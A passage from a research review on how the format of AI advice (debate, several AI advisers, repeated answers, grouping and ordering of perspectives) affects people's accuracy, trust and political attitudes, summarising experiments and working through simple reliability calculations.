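These results support showing both sides less strongly than they appear to, because the single adviser was not like an ordinary chatbot. Rahman and colleagues assigned its side at random, so it argued for the truth only about half the time, and a participant who followed it blindly would have done no better than chance. This is a sensible way to test whether people can resist a persuasive but unreliable system. It provides much weaker evidence about whether two advisers would beat one that is designed to give the right answer and usually does.

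### When the adviser is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic adviser, the model GPT-3.5. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly, and they told participants that it was usually but not always right.

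Participants made a first guess, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers.

| | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First guesses, all participants | 55% | 51% to 58% |
| Conversation only | 69% | 65% to 73% |
| Both arguments, then conversation | 73% | 69% to 77% |
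| The model's direct answers | 75% | Fixed by design |

The planned test found no significant advantage in how much accuracy improved, despite the difference between 69 and 73 per cent. Participants who only talked to the model were significantly less accurate than its direct answers, so they would have done better by copying them. Those who read both arguments did not differ significantly from the model in accuracy.

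Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9, while the others multiplied them by about 5. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end at 74 per cent instead of 83. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They did not detect a matching loss of accuracy when the model was right.

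However, the extra caution worsened calibration. The average Brier score was 0.376 with both arguments and 0.329 without them, a significant difference in the opposite direction from Rahman and colleagues' result. Recchia and colleagues explain that participants who didn't see the arguments put more confidence in a model that was usually right, so their confidence was more often justified. The two experiments are consistent, because doubt improves calibration when the adviser is unreliable but can worsen it when the adviser is mostly correct.

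Participants sometimes found the model's errors by themselves. Of the 192 questions on which its direct answer was wrong, they got 72 right. In 40 of these cases, they drew contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, so those participants did not have to overcome bad advice. Catching contradictions may also become harder as models become more consistent.

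A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how strongly a single answer can influence the research people do after seeing it. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the model, but it did not improve their accuracy (73 per cent with the list, 74 without). Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer scored 73 per cent.

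That last group is too small to support firm conclusions, but research is a poor safeguard if it leaves people more confident in a wrong answer. People who already have an answer in mind may treat each detail that fits it as confirmation. Showing them an opposing argument alongside the answer could be more useful than advising them to check the answer afterwards.

### How reliable one adviser has to be

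The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the value of hearing a second side depends on how often the first is right. Rahman and colleagues did not calculate how reliable a single adviser would need to be to match two opposing ones, but this can be estimated from their published counts.

A single adviser argued for the correct answer in 218 sessions, and participants ended up right in about 183 of them, or 84 per cent. It argued for the wrong answer in 230 sessions, and participants ended up right in about 86, or 37 per cent. If an adviser is right with probability p, the expected share of correct answers is 84 per cent of the cases where it is right plus 37 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. With two opposing advisers, the share was 70 per cent. The two are equal when:

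0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70

0.47p = 0.33

p ≈ 0.70

These participants would therefore have done better hearing an adviser alone than hearing it debate an opponent, provided the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of reliability and for a person who always adopts the adviser's answer.

| How often the adviser is right | Correct after one adviser | Correct after two opposing advisers | Correct if the person always follows the adviser |
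|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

The figure for two advisers stays the same because one always argues for the truth and the other always argues against it. As a single adviser becomes more reliable, adding an opponent increasingly just makes a false claim sound plausible, which is a form of false balance.

The calculation assumes that people would trust a better adviser as much as they trusted Rahman and colleagues' random one. They might trust it more, and would then be right more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment offers a rough check, since its participants knew that the model was usually right. They answered correctly on about 82 per cent of the questions that the model got right and 38 per cent of those it got wrong, which is close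 to 84 and 37. The comparison is imperfect because half of these participants had also read both arguments, and the other half must have scored below 38 per cent when the model was wrong.

The break-even point is also imprecise. Treating every session as independent gives a range of roughly 58 to 83 per cent, and the true uncertainty is larger because each participant took part in several sessions. Still, in the house-price experiment on evaluative AI, evidence for every answer lost its advantage over a recommendation at a similar point, 76 per cent. The tasks were very different, so the similarity may be partly luck, but both results suggest that an adviser doesn't have to be nearly perfect for its own answer to be more useful than a balanced case.

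For a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, the calculation predicts 72 per cent accuracy with one adviser and 70 with two. Recchia and colleagues observed 69 and 73. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the study's design could also matter. Its participants could read both arguments and then ask the model for its own answer, whereas Rahman and colleagues' participants only heard advisers defending assigned sides. Giving a conclusion and then the best case against it might keep most of the benefit of a reliable adviser while helping readers notice when the adviser is wrong.

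The relevant measure of reliability is how often the system is right about questions like the one at hand. A system could be right about 95 per cent of all medical questions but only 60 per cent of those on which studies conflict. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than current models. Better models should be right more often, which favours a single answer, but they can probably also argue more persuasively for a false one. The experiments don't show which change matters more.

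### Disputes about values

The break-even calculation does not apply to a question such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The answer depends on how much a quiet street is worth, so no adviser can be scored as right 70 per cent of the time. Recent experiments on political conversations with AI therefore mainly measure how people feel about those who disagree with them and how far apart they think the two sides are.

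*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared hearing opposing arguments with producing them. The study included 527 people in the United States, 469 of whom discussed political issues such as postal voting with a chatbot. Some argued for their own view while the chatbot argued against it, and others had to argue against their own view. The other 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view without AI.

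Immediately after the conversation, people who had defended their own view and heard the other side from the chatbot had moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing position than people who had argued against themselves. The difference between how they rated people who agreed and disagreed with them had also shrunk by 0.21 standard deviations more. The researchers had expected people to gain more from arguing against themselves, as students had in earlier classroom studies. Compared with people who defended their own view in an essay, those who defended it to the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further and reported a better understanding of the other side's perspective, by 0.74.

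These results fit the earlier evidence that reading counterarguments can work better than writing them. But people who had to argue against themselves may have benefited later. Their general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the two weeks after the first conversation, whereas the other group's rose only during the conversation. This delayed benefit is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues had not planned the analysis, and neither group showed a significant increase over the whole experiment.

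Among people who argued against their own view, a collaborative discussion reduced hostility by 0.26 standard deviations more than an adversarial debate did. Tone made no significant difference among those who defended their own view. However, people who heard the other side while defending their view against the chatbot expressed less support for democratic norms afterwards than essay writers on the same side, by 0.35 standard deviations.

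In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, with each rated from 0 to 100. The average gap before the discussion was 47.5 points.

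Polarisation fell most when the chatbot's opinion was not the one most people would expect from its party. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, one from the other party that agreed reduced the difference in warmth by 5.3 points, or 11 per cent of its starting level. One from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points. These two chatbots also reduced the gap people saw between the parties on the issue, by 9.6 and 4.6 points respectively. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed reduced the difference in warmth by 3.0 points, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out people who had misread the chatbot's position.

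Participants' own views on the issues did not detectably change, which is reassuring for anyone worried that such conversations manipulate opinions. But lower polarisation does not always mean better understanding. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, people became less polarised mainly because they felt colder towards that party. And someone who meets one agreeable opponent and then thinks the parties are closer together may have corrected an exaggerated view of the gap or formed a misleading one. Kim and colleagues measured how far apart people think the parties are, but did not compare this with what party members actually believe.

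When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people whose chatbot had belonged to their own party and disagreed with them still thought the party was further from their own position. Satisfaction with the conversations was also 0.28 points lower on a five-point scale when the chatbot belonged to the other party and agreed, and 0.80 points lower when it belonged to their own party and disagreed. An AI company that judged its system by user ratings would have a reason to avoid such disagreement.

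In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants prepare with a chatbot before discussing a social issue online with another person. The chatbot opposed their view, supported it or presented both sides. Participants whose chatbot constantly opposed them were more likely to change their opinion than those in the other two groups, but they trusted the chatbot less. More opinion change could be a sign of learning when a factual question has a known answer. On a question about values, the smaller shift after a balanced conversation may mean that people considered both sides and still had good reasons for their original view.

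## Advice from several AI systems at once

The debate experiments gave each side one adviser. Someone who asks several AI systems the same question may get an uneven split, such as four systems giving one answer and one giving the other, and may treat that split as evidence. How reliable that evidence is depends mostly on whether the systems make their mistakes independently.

### When mistakes cancel out

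If three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five advisers, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time.

The benefit varies a great deal from question to question, depending on how the advisers split. If both answers are equally likely at the start, each adviser multiplies the odds of the recommended answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and two advisers who disagree cancel each other out. A 3–2 split leaves one net vote, so the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 4–1 split leaves three net votes and odds of about 13 to 1, or 93 per cent. When all five agree, the odds are about 69 to 1, or 99 per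 cent.

These figures change if the advisers share a source. Suppose all five give the same answer on half of the questions, and that answer is right 70 per cent of the time. On the other half, they answer independently, as before.

| Split among five advisers | Independent: share of questions | Independent: majority right | Half shared: share of questions | Half shared: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
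| 5–0 | 17% | 99% | 59% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% | 19% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% | 22% | 70% |
| All questions | 100% | 84% | 100% | 77% |

Overall accuracy falls only from 84 to 77 per cent, but unanimity is no longer near-proof, since five matching answers are wrong about a quarter of the time. In this example, a 4–1 split is more trustworthy than a 5–0 one, because the dissenting answer shows that the advisers aren't all repeating the same source.

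The accuracy of advisers can also matter more than their number. One adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time beats a majority vote of three independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time.

### AI systems tend to make the same mistakes

Several studies find that language models make overlapping mistakes, as one would expect since they learn from overlapping text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent). Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. However, a user may not know in advance which model is best, and voting could still beat picking one at random.

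Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. By that formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. However, the human range comes from other research, and events that nobody could foresee raise the correlation by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

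*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates made by small models. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, so combining them would remove the scatter. But the average itself was often wrong, and more repetitions would not correct it. Switching to another model gave limited help because different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values.

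It isn't clear how much users gain by choosing systems from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but the study of numerical estimates could not distinguish models of the same family from others. The 2025 study also found more overlap among more accurate models. If that trend continues, better systems will be wrong less often, but their agreement will add less to any one system's answer.

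### Pressure to agree

People can also follow a group for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, when people go along because they assume the others probably know better, from normative conformity, when they go along to fit in. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, people gave the same wrong answer as a unanimous group in 37 per cent of trials on average, although the right answer was obvious.

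Following a majority because it may be right (informational conformity) can be sensible, as the 99 per cent figure for five independent advisers shows. Following it to fit in (normative conformity) has no such justification when the group consists of chatbots, which can't reward or exclude anyone. The term "conformity pressure" covers both, and researchers can't distinguish them if they record only whether people switched to the majority's answer.

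*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the effect of hearing more voices from the effect of hearing more arguments. In the study, 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. One issue was whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads. The agents agreed with the participant on one issue and disagreed on the other. The content of the discussion was the same in every group, so participants with more agents heard the same arguments from more voices.

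People who disagreed with three agents moved half a point towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who disagreed with one moved slightly away from it. Five agents did not produce a larger shift than three. People also felt more pressure to fit in with several agents than with one, but they didn't regard the agents' information as better evidence. When asked directly, one of the 31 people with a single agent reported pressure to agree, compared with four of 33 with three agents and six of 30 with five.

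This result is worrying for disputes about values, because hearing an argument about self-driving cars from three agents instead of one gives nobody a better reason to accept it. However, the groups were small, and when Song and colleagues analysed the two issues separately, the number of agents affected opinions on only one. The discussion's host also pointed out when the agents agreed, which an ordinary display of several answers might not do.

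### One, three or five AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's predictions on questions with correct answers. Each of their 348 participants in Japan predicted one of three things: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants first made their own prediction. They then read the AIs' predictions one after another, with a short explanation of each, and gave a final answer.

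The AIs were decision trees, simple statistical models that classify a case through a series of questions about it. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that each classified 35 of the 50 cases correctly, or 70 per cent, and used GPT-4o to turn each tree's main reasons into text. Of the participants, 260 saw one, three or five AIs. The other 88 saw three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational tone.

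Before any advice, participants were right 64 per cent of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6 per cent with one AI and 73.7 per cent with three. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64 per cent with one AI and 68 per cent with three. Both differences were significant, but they amount to only one and a half to two more correct answers in 50. The number of AIs had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending, and five AIs did not significantly outperform one on any task.

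The experiment doesn't show that three advisers are better than five. A gain can be significant with three and non-significant with five even if the two panels are equally useful, and each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 participants. In the dating task, the advantage of five AIs over one was fairly close to significant (p = 0.064). The safer conclusion is that any benefit from the fourth and fifth AI was too small for the experiment to detect.

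Whether people followed the AIs depended much more on how the panel split than on its size. The table shows how often people advised by five AIs gave up their own prediction when most of the panel disagreed with it.

| Panel split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting AI significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. Dissent also helped people keep correct predictions. With three AIs, participants in the income task kept a correct prediction against a wrong majority 21 per cent of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 60 per cent when one dissented. But dissent also made people more likely to reject good advice. When they were wrong and the majority was right, they switched 90 per cent of the time after a unanimous panel and 46 per cent after a split one.

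Tsuchiya and Baba describe the reaction to unanimity as overreliance, which is accurate for the cases where all the AIs were wrong. But participants couldn't know which cases those were, and unanimous panels were usually right. Someone who followed every unanimous panel would have made some avoidable mistakes but still done better than someone who trusted their own judgment. The same habit would be riskier with language models that share many of their errors.

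The experiment provides more evidence that people treated agreement among the AIs as information than that they felt social pressure. Average ratings of how pushy the AIs seemed stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not rise significantly with the number of AIs. Giving the AIs names and faces changed neither accuracy nor reliance on average. Some participants wrote that a majority made them feel they had to go along. Among people who saw five AIs in the reoffending task, those who felt more pressure also switched more often, but this was one significant correlation among nine, so it may be due to chance.

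### Did split panels overload people?

Participants' accuracy rose significantly on all three tasks after the panel split 4–1, but on none after it split 3–2. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from information overload. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 split gives little information about which answer is correct.

The ideal case from earlier gives a rough idea of how much improvement to expect. If the AIs were independent and people started at 64 per cent accuracy, always following the majority would raise accuracy to 99 per cent after a 5–0 vote, 93 per cent after 4–1 and 70 per cent after 3–2. But when people had disagreed with the majority, they switched to its answer about 73, 51 and 26 per cent of the time, averaged over the three tasks. Multiplying each possible gain by the matching switching rate gives expected improvements of about 25, 15 and 2 percentage points. The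 real gains would have been smaller, since the AIs were not independent and people found some cases easier than others. Still, we would expect almost no improvement after a 3–2 vote even if nobody was confused, and a two-point gain could easily go undetected in groups of about 30 people.

The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern either. Participants with five AIs read five explanations whether the panel split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. If five explanations were too many to process, accuracy should also have suffered after 4–1 splits. Any overload must have come from the conflict between the explanations.

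At the end, participants rated from 0 to 6 how much the AIs had confused them, and these ratings give little evidence of overload.

| AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.40 | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| Three | 2.41 | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Five | 2.43 | 2.11 | 2.09 |

None of the differences between panel sizes was significant, and in two of the three tasks people with five AIs reported slightly less confusion than people with three. These ratings can't rule out confusion on particular cases, though, because each participant gave one rating for all 50 cases. Someone confused by the 3–2 splits but reassured by the unanimous panels might have reported no more confusion than anyone else. Confidence fell significantly after 3–2 splits in the income and reoffending tasks, but it should fall when advisers disagree.

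The best evidence for overload comes from comparing advice from three AIs with advice from five. In the ideal case, a 2–1 split carries as much information as a 3–2 split, because the majority leads by one vote in both. Yet participants improved significantly after 2–1 splits on all three tasks. They also followed 2–1 majorities more often than 3–2 majorities. In the income task, for example, they followed 2–1 majorities in 44 per cent of disagreements and 3–2 majorities in 30 per cent.

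Even this comparison can be explained without overload. Suppose half the cases are easy, so that 85 per cent of the AIs get them right, and half are hard, so that only 55 per cent do. The AIs would still be right 70 per cent of the time overall. But 3–2 splits would come from hard cases more often than 2–1 splits would, so the majority would be right 61 per cent of the time in a 3–2 split and 65 per cent in a 2–1 split. People may also respond to the share of AIs in favour instead of the net votes, and that share is 67 per cent in a 2–1 split and 60 per cent in a 3–2 split.

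A researcher could separate these possible causes by showing some people only the vote count for the same 3–2 splits, without the five explanations, and measuring confusion after each case. If people who saw only the count improved and people who saw the explanations didn't, overload would be the likely cause. On the present evidence, the lack of information explains most of the pattern, though conflicting explanations may also overload people somewhat.

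### A second opinion

A second, equally reliable adviser can help a reader, even though two advisers can't form a majority when they disagree. If both are independent and right 70 per cent of the time, they agree on 58 per cent of questions and are right on 84 per cent of those. A reader who follows them when they agree and otherwise relies on an independent judgment that is right 64 per cent of the time would be right on 76 per cent of all questions. That is better than following either adviser alone, but a reader who knows nothing about the subject and has to guess when they disagree would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

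A second opinion doesn't seem to help people judge when to follow an AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people saw an AI's recommendation while judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, with 428 participants, some people always saw another person's judgment next to the AI's. They followed the AI less when it was wrong and also less when it was right, so their accuracy did not change significantly. Disagreement between the two made people less likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was correct, but agreement did not make them more likely to follow it.

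In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no detectable difference, which suggests that people were reacting to the disagreement rather than to who disagreed. In two of the four groups with second opinions, overall accuracy was lower than in the group without them.

Part of the problem was that the second opinion often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. In the third experiment, 336 people did the same kind of task, and some could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often, without becoming more likely to reject right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising but less secure than the others, because participants chose whether to ask. Someone who doubts an AI's answer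 about cloth masks may benefit more from a second system than someone who gets two answers every time.

### Several answers from one model

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it generates each word partly at random. Showing readers several of its answers is an easy way to reveal this variation and the uncertainty in its output, but the answers are not independent opinions.

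Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten, one of which used colour to mark similar passages. Each person had one question throughout, such as who invented the light bulb or how to balance work and life. Mental load did not rise significantly with several answers, but this is weak evidence because such a small study could easily miss a real increase and participants had at most a few minutes with each set.

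In the interviews, one participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. This was a fair judgment, since most of the answers were wrong. Others took agreement as proof that an answer was right. One said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer stayed the same. But the research on numerical estimates shows that a model can repeat the same mistake, so even ten matching answers may all be wrong.

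In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) measured what people learned from inconsistent answers. They gave 252 people one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read.

Inconsistent passages lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their comprehension after the analysis adjusted for other differences, including how many of the passages were correct. Without that adjustment, average scores were similar for people who saw consistent and inconsistent passages. The benefit was clearest with two passages. With three, inconsistency had no significant effect on comprehension, and in simulations of models with different accuracy, three passages tended to lower comprehension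 while two raised it.

Inconsistency also made people less willing to follow the AI. Of the 57 participants whose first answer differed from the AI's and who then saw only consistent passages, 54 switched to the AI's answer, including 18 of the 19 who had first answered correctly. When three passages disagreed, about 70 per cent of those whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to it.

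Some participants with three passages just counted how many gave each answer. One was confident in Germany because it came up twice, but the matching passages were paraphrases of each other, so the second added no evidence. This is the same shallow processing as counting arguments, and two passages prevent it because they can't produce a majority. The experiment used only one question, and Lee and colleagues edited the passages by hand, so the advantage of two passages over three may not hold for other topics.

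Contradictions within one answer can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with wrong answers significantly less often when the explanation was inconsistent, although they still agreed 69.7 per cent of the time. The study did not include inconsistent explanations of correct answers, so it can't show whether inconsistency would also make people reject those.

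### Advisers with different roles

Several AI systems can do different jobs rather than all answer the same question, as in the two experiments that Kumar and colleagues report in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*.

In the first experiment, people practised two maths problems and later solved similar ones without help. One group practised with Bob, an AI tutor who gave feedback and hints. Another practised with two AI peers, Alice, who made arithmetic mistakes, and Charlie, who misunderstood concepts. A third group had all three, and a control group had no help or feedback. The researchers told participants about the peers' weaknesses in advance, so nobody had reason to treat the peers' answers as extra evidence of the right one.

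| Help during practice | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|
| None | About 42% |
| Peers only | About 48% |
| Tutor only | About 59% |
| Tutor and peers | About 65% |

The tutor clearly helped. It is uncertain whether the peers did, because peers alone were not significantly better than no help, and the tutor with peers was not significantly better than the tutor alone. With about 79 people per group and two test answers each, a rough calculation puts the effect of adding peers to the tutor between a loss of 5 percentage points and a gain of 17.

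The experiment was too small to settle this. Kumar and colleagues had estimated that they would need about 600 people to detect differences of five points reliably. They recruited 614, but only 315 passed their checks for attention and authenticity. Their planned statistical model also failed to produce a result, so they used simpler tests that they had not specified in advance.

In the second experiment, the essay study mentioned earlier, people wrote two short essays with no AI, with one assistant, or with both Claude and ChatGPT. The two assistants had different roles. For example, on an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. Of the 419 people recruited, 247 produced usable essays.

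One assistant raised essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and two raised it by 0.23, a difference that was not significant. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and was also one of the assistants, but its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed than people with one, and they found the support less helpful. One participant described losing focus when suggestions from both assistants popped up during writing.

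The advantage of two assistants was in the variety of ideas across writers. Essays written with one assistant were more alike than essays written without AI, with average similarity scores of 0.748 and 0.735. Essays written with two assistants scored 0.737, almost the same as those written without AI. The difference between one and two assistants fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and it's unclear from the experiment whether the second assistant, the different model or the assigned roles made the difference.

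This also benefits a group more than the individual writer. If thousands of residents used two differently instructed AI assistants, rather than one, to help with their submissions on a car-free centre, a city council might hear a wider range of ideas. Each resident's essay would be of about the same quality as with one assistant, and writing it might be more stressful.

### How many advisers to ask

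For predictions and factual questions, the evidence slightly favours three advisers over one, but only if they are about equally reliable and make different mistakes. There is no good evidence for consulting five. A user who knows which system is most accurate on a subject may do better to ask only that one, as the results on Colombian law suggest. On the mask question, five matching answers from chatbots would be weaker evidence than one answer that reported the filtration tests.

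Two answers seem more useful for checking advice than for settling a question by vote. They can reveal a model's uncertainty and give readers a reason to look more closely. Always showing a second opinion also makes people more sceptical of correct advice, so offering one on request is probably better. In the knee decision, if two systems gave different answers about what surgery achieves, the patient would have a good reason to ask a doctor, but neither system can determine how much the patient minds an operation.

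The evidence doesn't clearly support using any particular number of AI systems for learning or writing. In maths, most of the demonstrated gain comes from a single tutor. A second writing assistant makes sense mainly when variety across many writers matters.

Consulting more advisers is a poor way to add perspectives on a dispute about values. Five chatbots that favour closing the city centre to cars may all give the same reason, and their agreement could pressure a reader without telling them anything new. A single answer can include several perspectives and state each reason once.

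## Grouping, ordering and weighting the perspectives in an answer

The same four perspectives can leave readers with different impressions depending on how an answer presents them. It might list them in no particular order, group those with a shared concern under one heading, or include how strong the evidence is for each. Researchers have tested such changes mostly on menus, pension plans and news articles, so applying the results to AI answers takes some guesswork.

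### Headings with and without information

Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar (2008), in *The Mere Categorization Effect*, surveyed 391 people leaving the magazine aisles of ten supermarkets. Shoppers thought the selection was more varied in supermarkets that divided the magazines into more categories. The number of magazines, which ranged from 331 to 664, made little difference.

In an experiment, 61 students picked one of 144 magazines, displayed under either three or 18 headings. Those told to choose a magazine they didn't usually read were more satisfied with 18 headings than with three (7.5 against 6.2 out of 10). Those who chose one they read regularly were about equally satisfied either way.

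The second experiment tested whether the headings have to be meaningful. Mogilner and colleagues asked 132 people to choose from a menu of 50 coffees, either unsorted or in ten groups. The group labels described the coffee ("Nutty", "Spicy"), named invented coffee shops, or were letters of the alphabet. Everyone received the same coffee, whatever they had ordered. The table shows the average ratings, out of 7, from people who knew relatively little about coffee.

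| Menu | Satisfaction with the coffee | How much the labels helped them find the best option |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Descriptions | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Invented coffee shops | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Letters | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Labels such as "Category A" made people about as satisfied as real descriptions did, even though the labels didn't help them choose. Mogilner and colleagues explain that groups make the options seem more varied, which gives people a stronger sense of having made their own choice. An AI answer with the headings "Perspective A" to "Perspective D" might likewise seem broader and more satisfying than a plain list without helping readers understand the dispute any better.

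Each condition had only about 16 people, and later studies suggest that the effect of empty labels is limited to simple choices. Langner and Krengel (2013), in *The mere categorization effect for complex products*, found that only informative labels made mobile phones easier to choose for people who knew little about them, although empty labels worked as well when people chose by feeling. Lewis and Gill (2016), in *Is there a mere categorization effect in investment decisions?*, failed to extend the effect to investments. Decisions about knee surgery or traffic policy are more like choosing a phone or an investment than choosing a coffee, so headings in answers about them probably need to be informative.

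Informative headings can also mislead. Wang, in *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes*, found that when a boundary divides a continuous scale, such as calories, into "high" and "low", similar foods on either side of it seem more different than they are. In the same way, an answer that puts a Saturday car ban under "limited restrictions" and a weekday ban under "major restrictions" might make their supporters look like opponents.

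Rating perspectives within groups adds another risk. McDonald (2017) gave people complete information about several investments, then added ratings that compared each investment only with others in its category. The ratings added no new information but still changed people's decisions. If an answer about masks marked the best argument under "filtration" and the best one under "comfort", readers might think the two were equally good, even if one rested on laboratory tests and the other on a few opinions.

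The number of groups may matter too. Ülkümen, Chakravarti and Morwitz (2010) found that people who had just dealt with broad categories used fewer pieces of information in their next task than people who had just dealt with narrow ones. "For" and "against" are very broad headings, and they may encourage readers to look for a winning side.

### What comes first

The clearest evidence on order comes from lists of investments. NAPA-Net, a trade publication for pension advisers, describes research on American workplace pension plans in which funds listed later received less money. The researchers suggested listing funds by cost instead of alphabetically, so that the same bias would steer savers towards cheaper ones. Experience doesn't seem to remove such effects. In three experiments with 252 trustees who make investment decisions for pension schemes, Ayton and Clacher found that both the layout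 of a menu and the mix of options on it influenced the trustees' choices.

Voting advice applications gave a similar advantage to whichever party they listed first. Order can also matter to readers who don't have to choose, because those who stop after two paragraphs never see the third perspective.

On a factual question, it makes sense to put the best-supported answer first. A dispute about values has no such ranking, so a developer could randomise the order to keep any view from gaining an advantage across all users. Each reader would still see only one order, though, and could be swayed by it.

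An answer can also keep details hidden until readers choose to open them. This makes the page less crowded, but some readers will miss important parts, like the people in Kornowicz's experiment who did not open both sides of the evidence.

### Organising answers by what separates them

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that leads people through a question one step at a time. They criticise pluralistic AI systems for listing one answer after another. Asked whether we should fear death, such a system might summarise Epicurus, who thought death is nothing to us because we are not there to experience it, and Thomas Nagel, who disagreed. The reader learns that the two philosophers disagree but not why, how other views relate to theirs, or whether an important one is missing.

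The solution Ye and colleagues propose, a conceptual multiverse, adapts a statistical method called multiverse analysis. Two analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data because one excluded unusual cases and the other kept them. A multiverse analysis tries many reasonable combinations of such choices and reports how the conclusion changes. A conceptual multiverse does the same with the assumptions, framings and values behind an answer.

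In a simplified version of their example, the user first decides how to approach the question "Should we fear death?" One option is to say the answer depends on whether death deprives us of something valuable. A user who picks this option then has to say what we lose. If the user picks all the experience we would otherwise have had, the path ends with the answer that we should fear death because it takes that experience away.

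The user can then go back and start from what it is like to live knowing that you will die. That path might lead to the conclusion that death gives life its urgency and meaning, and that people who fear it misunderstand what it does for us. By tracing both answers back, the user finds that they separate at the first decision, which is what the question is about. A list of philosophers would not make this obvious.

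The interface shows one decision at a time, next to a map of the surrounding ones. Users can also start from an answer and look up the choices that led to it. This is useful because real multiverses are large. Those for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers.

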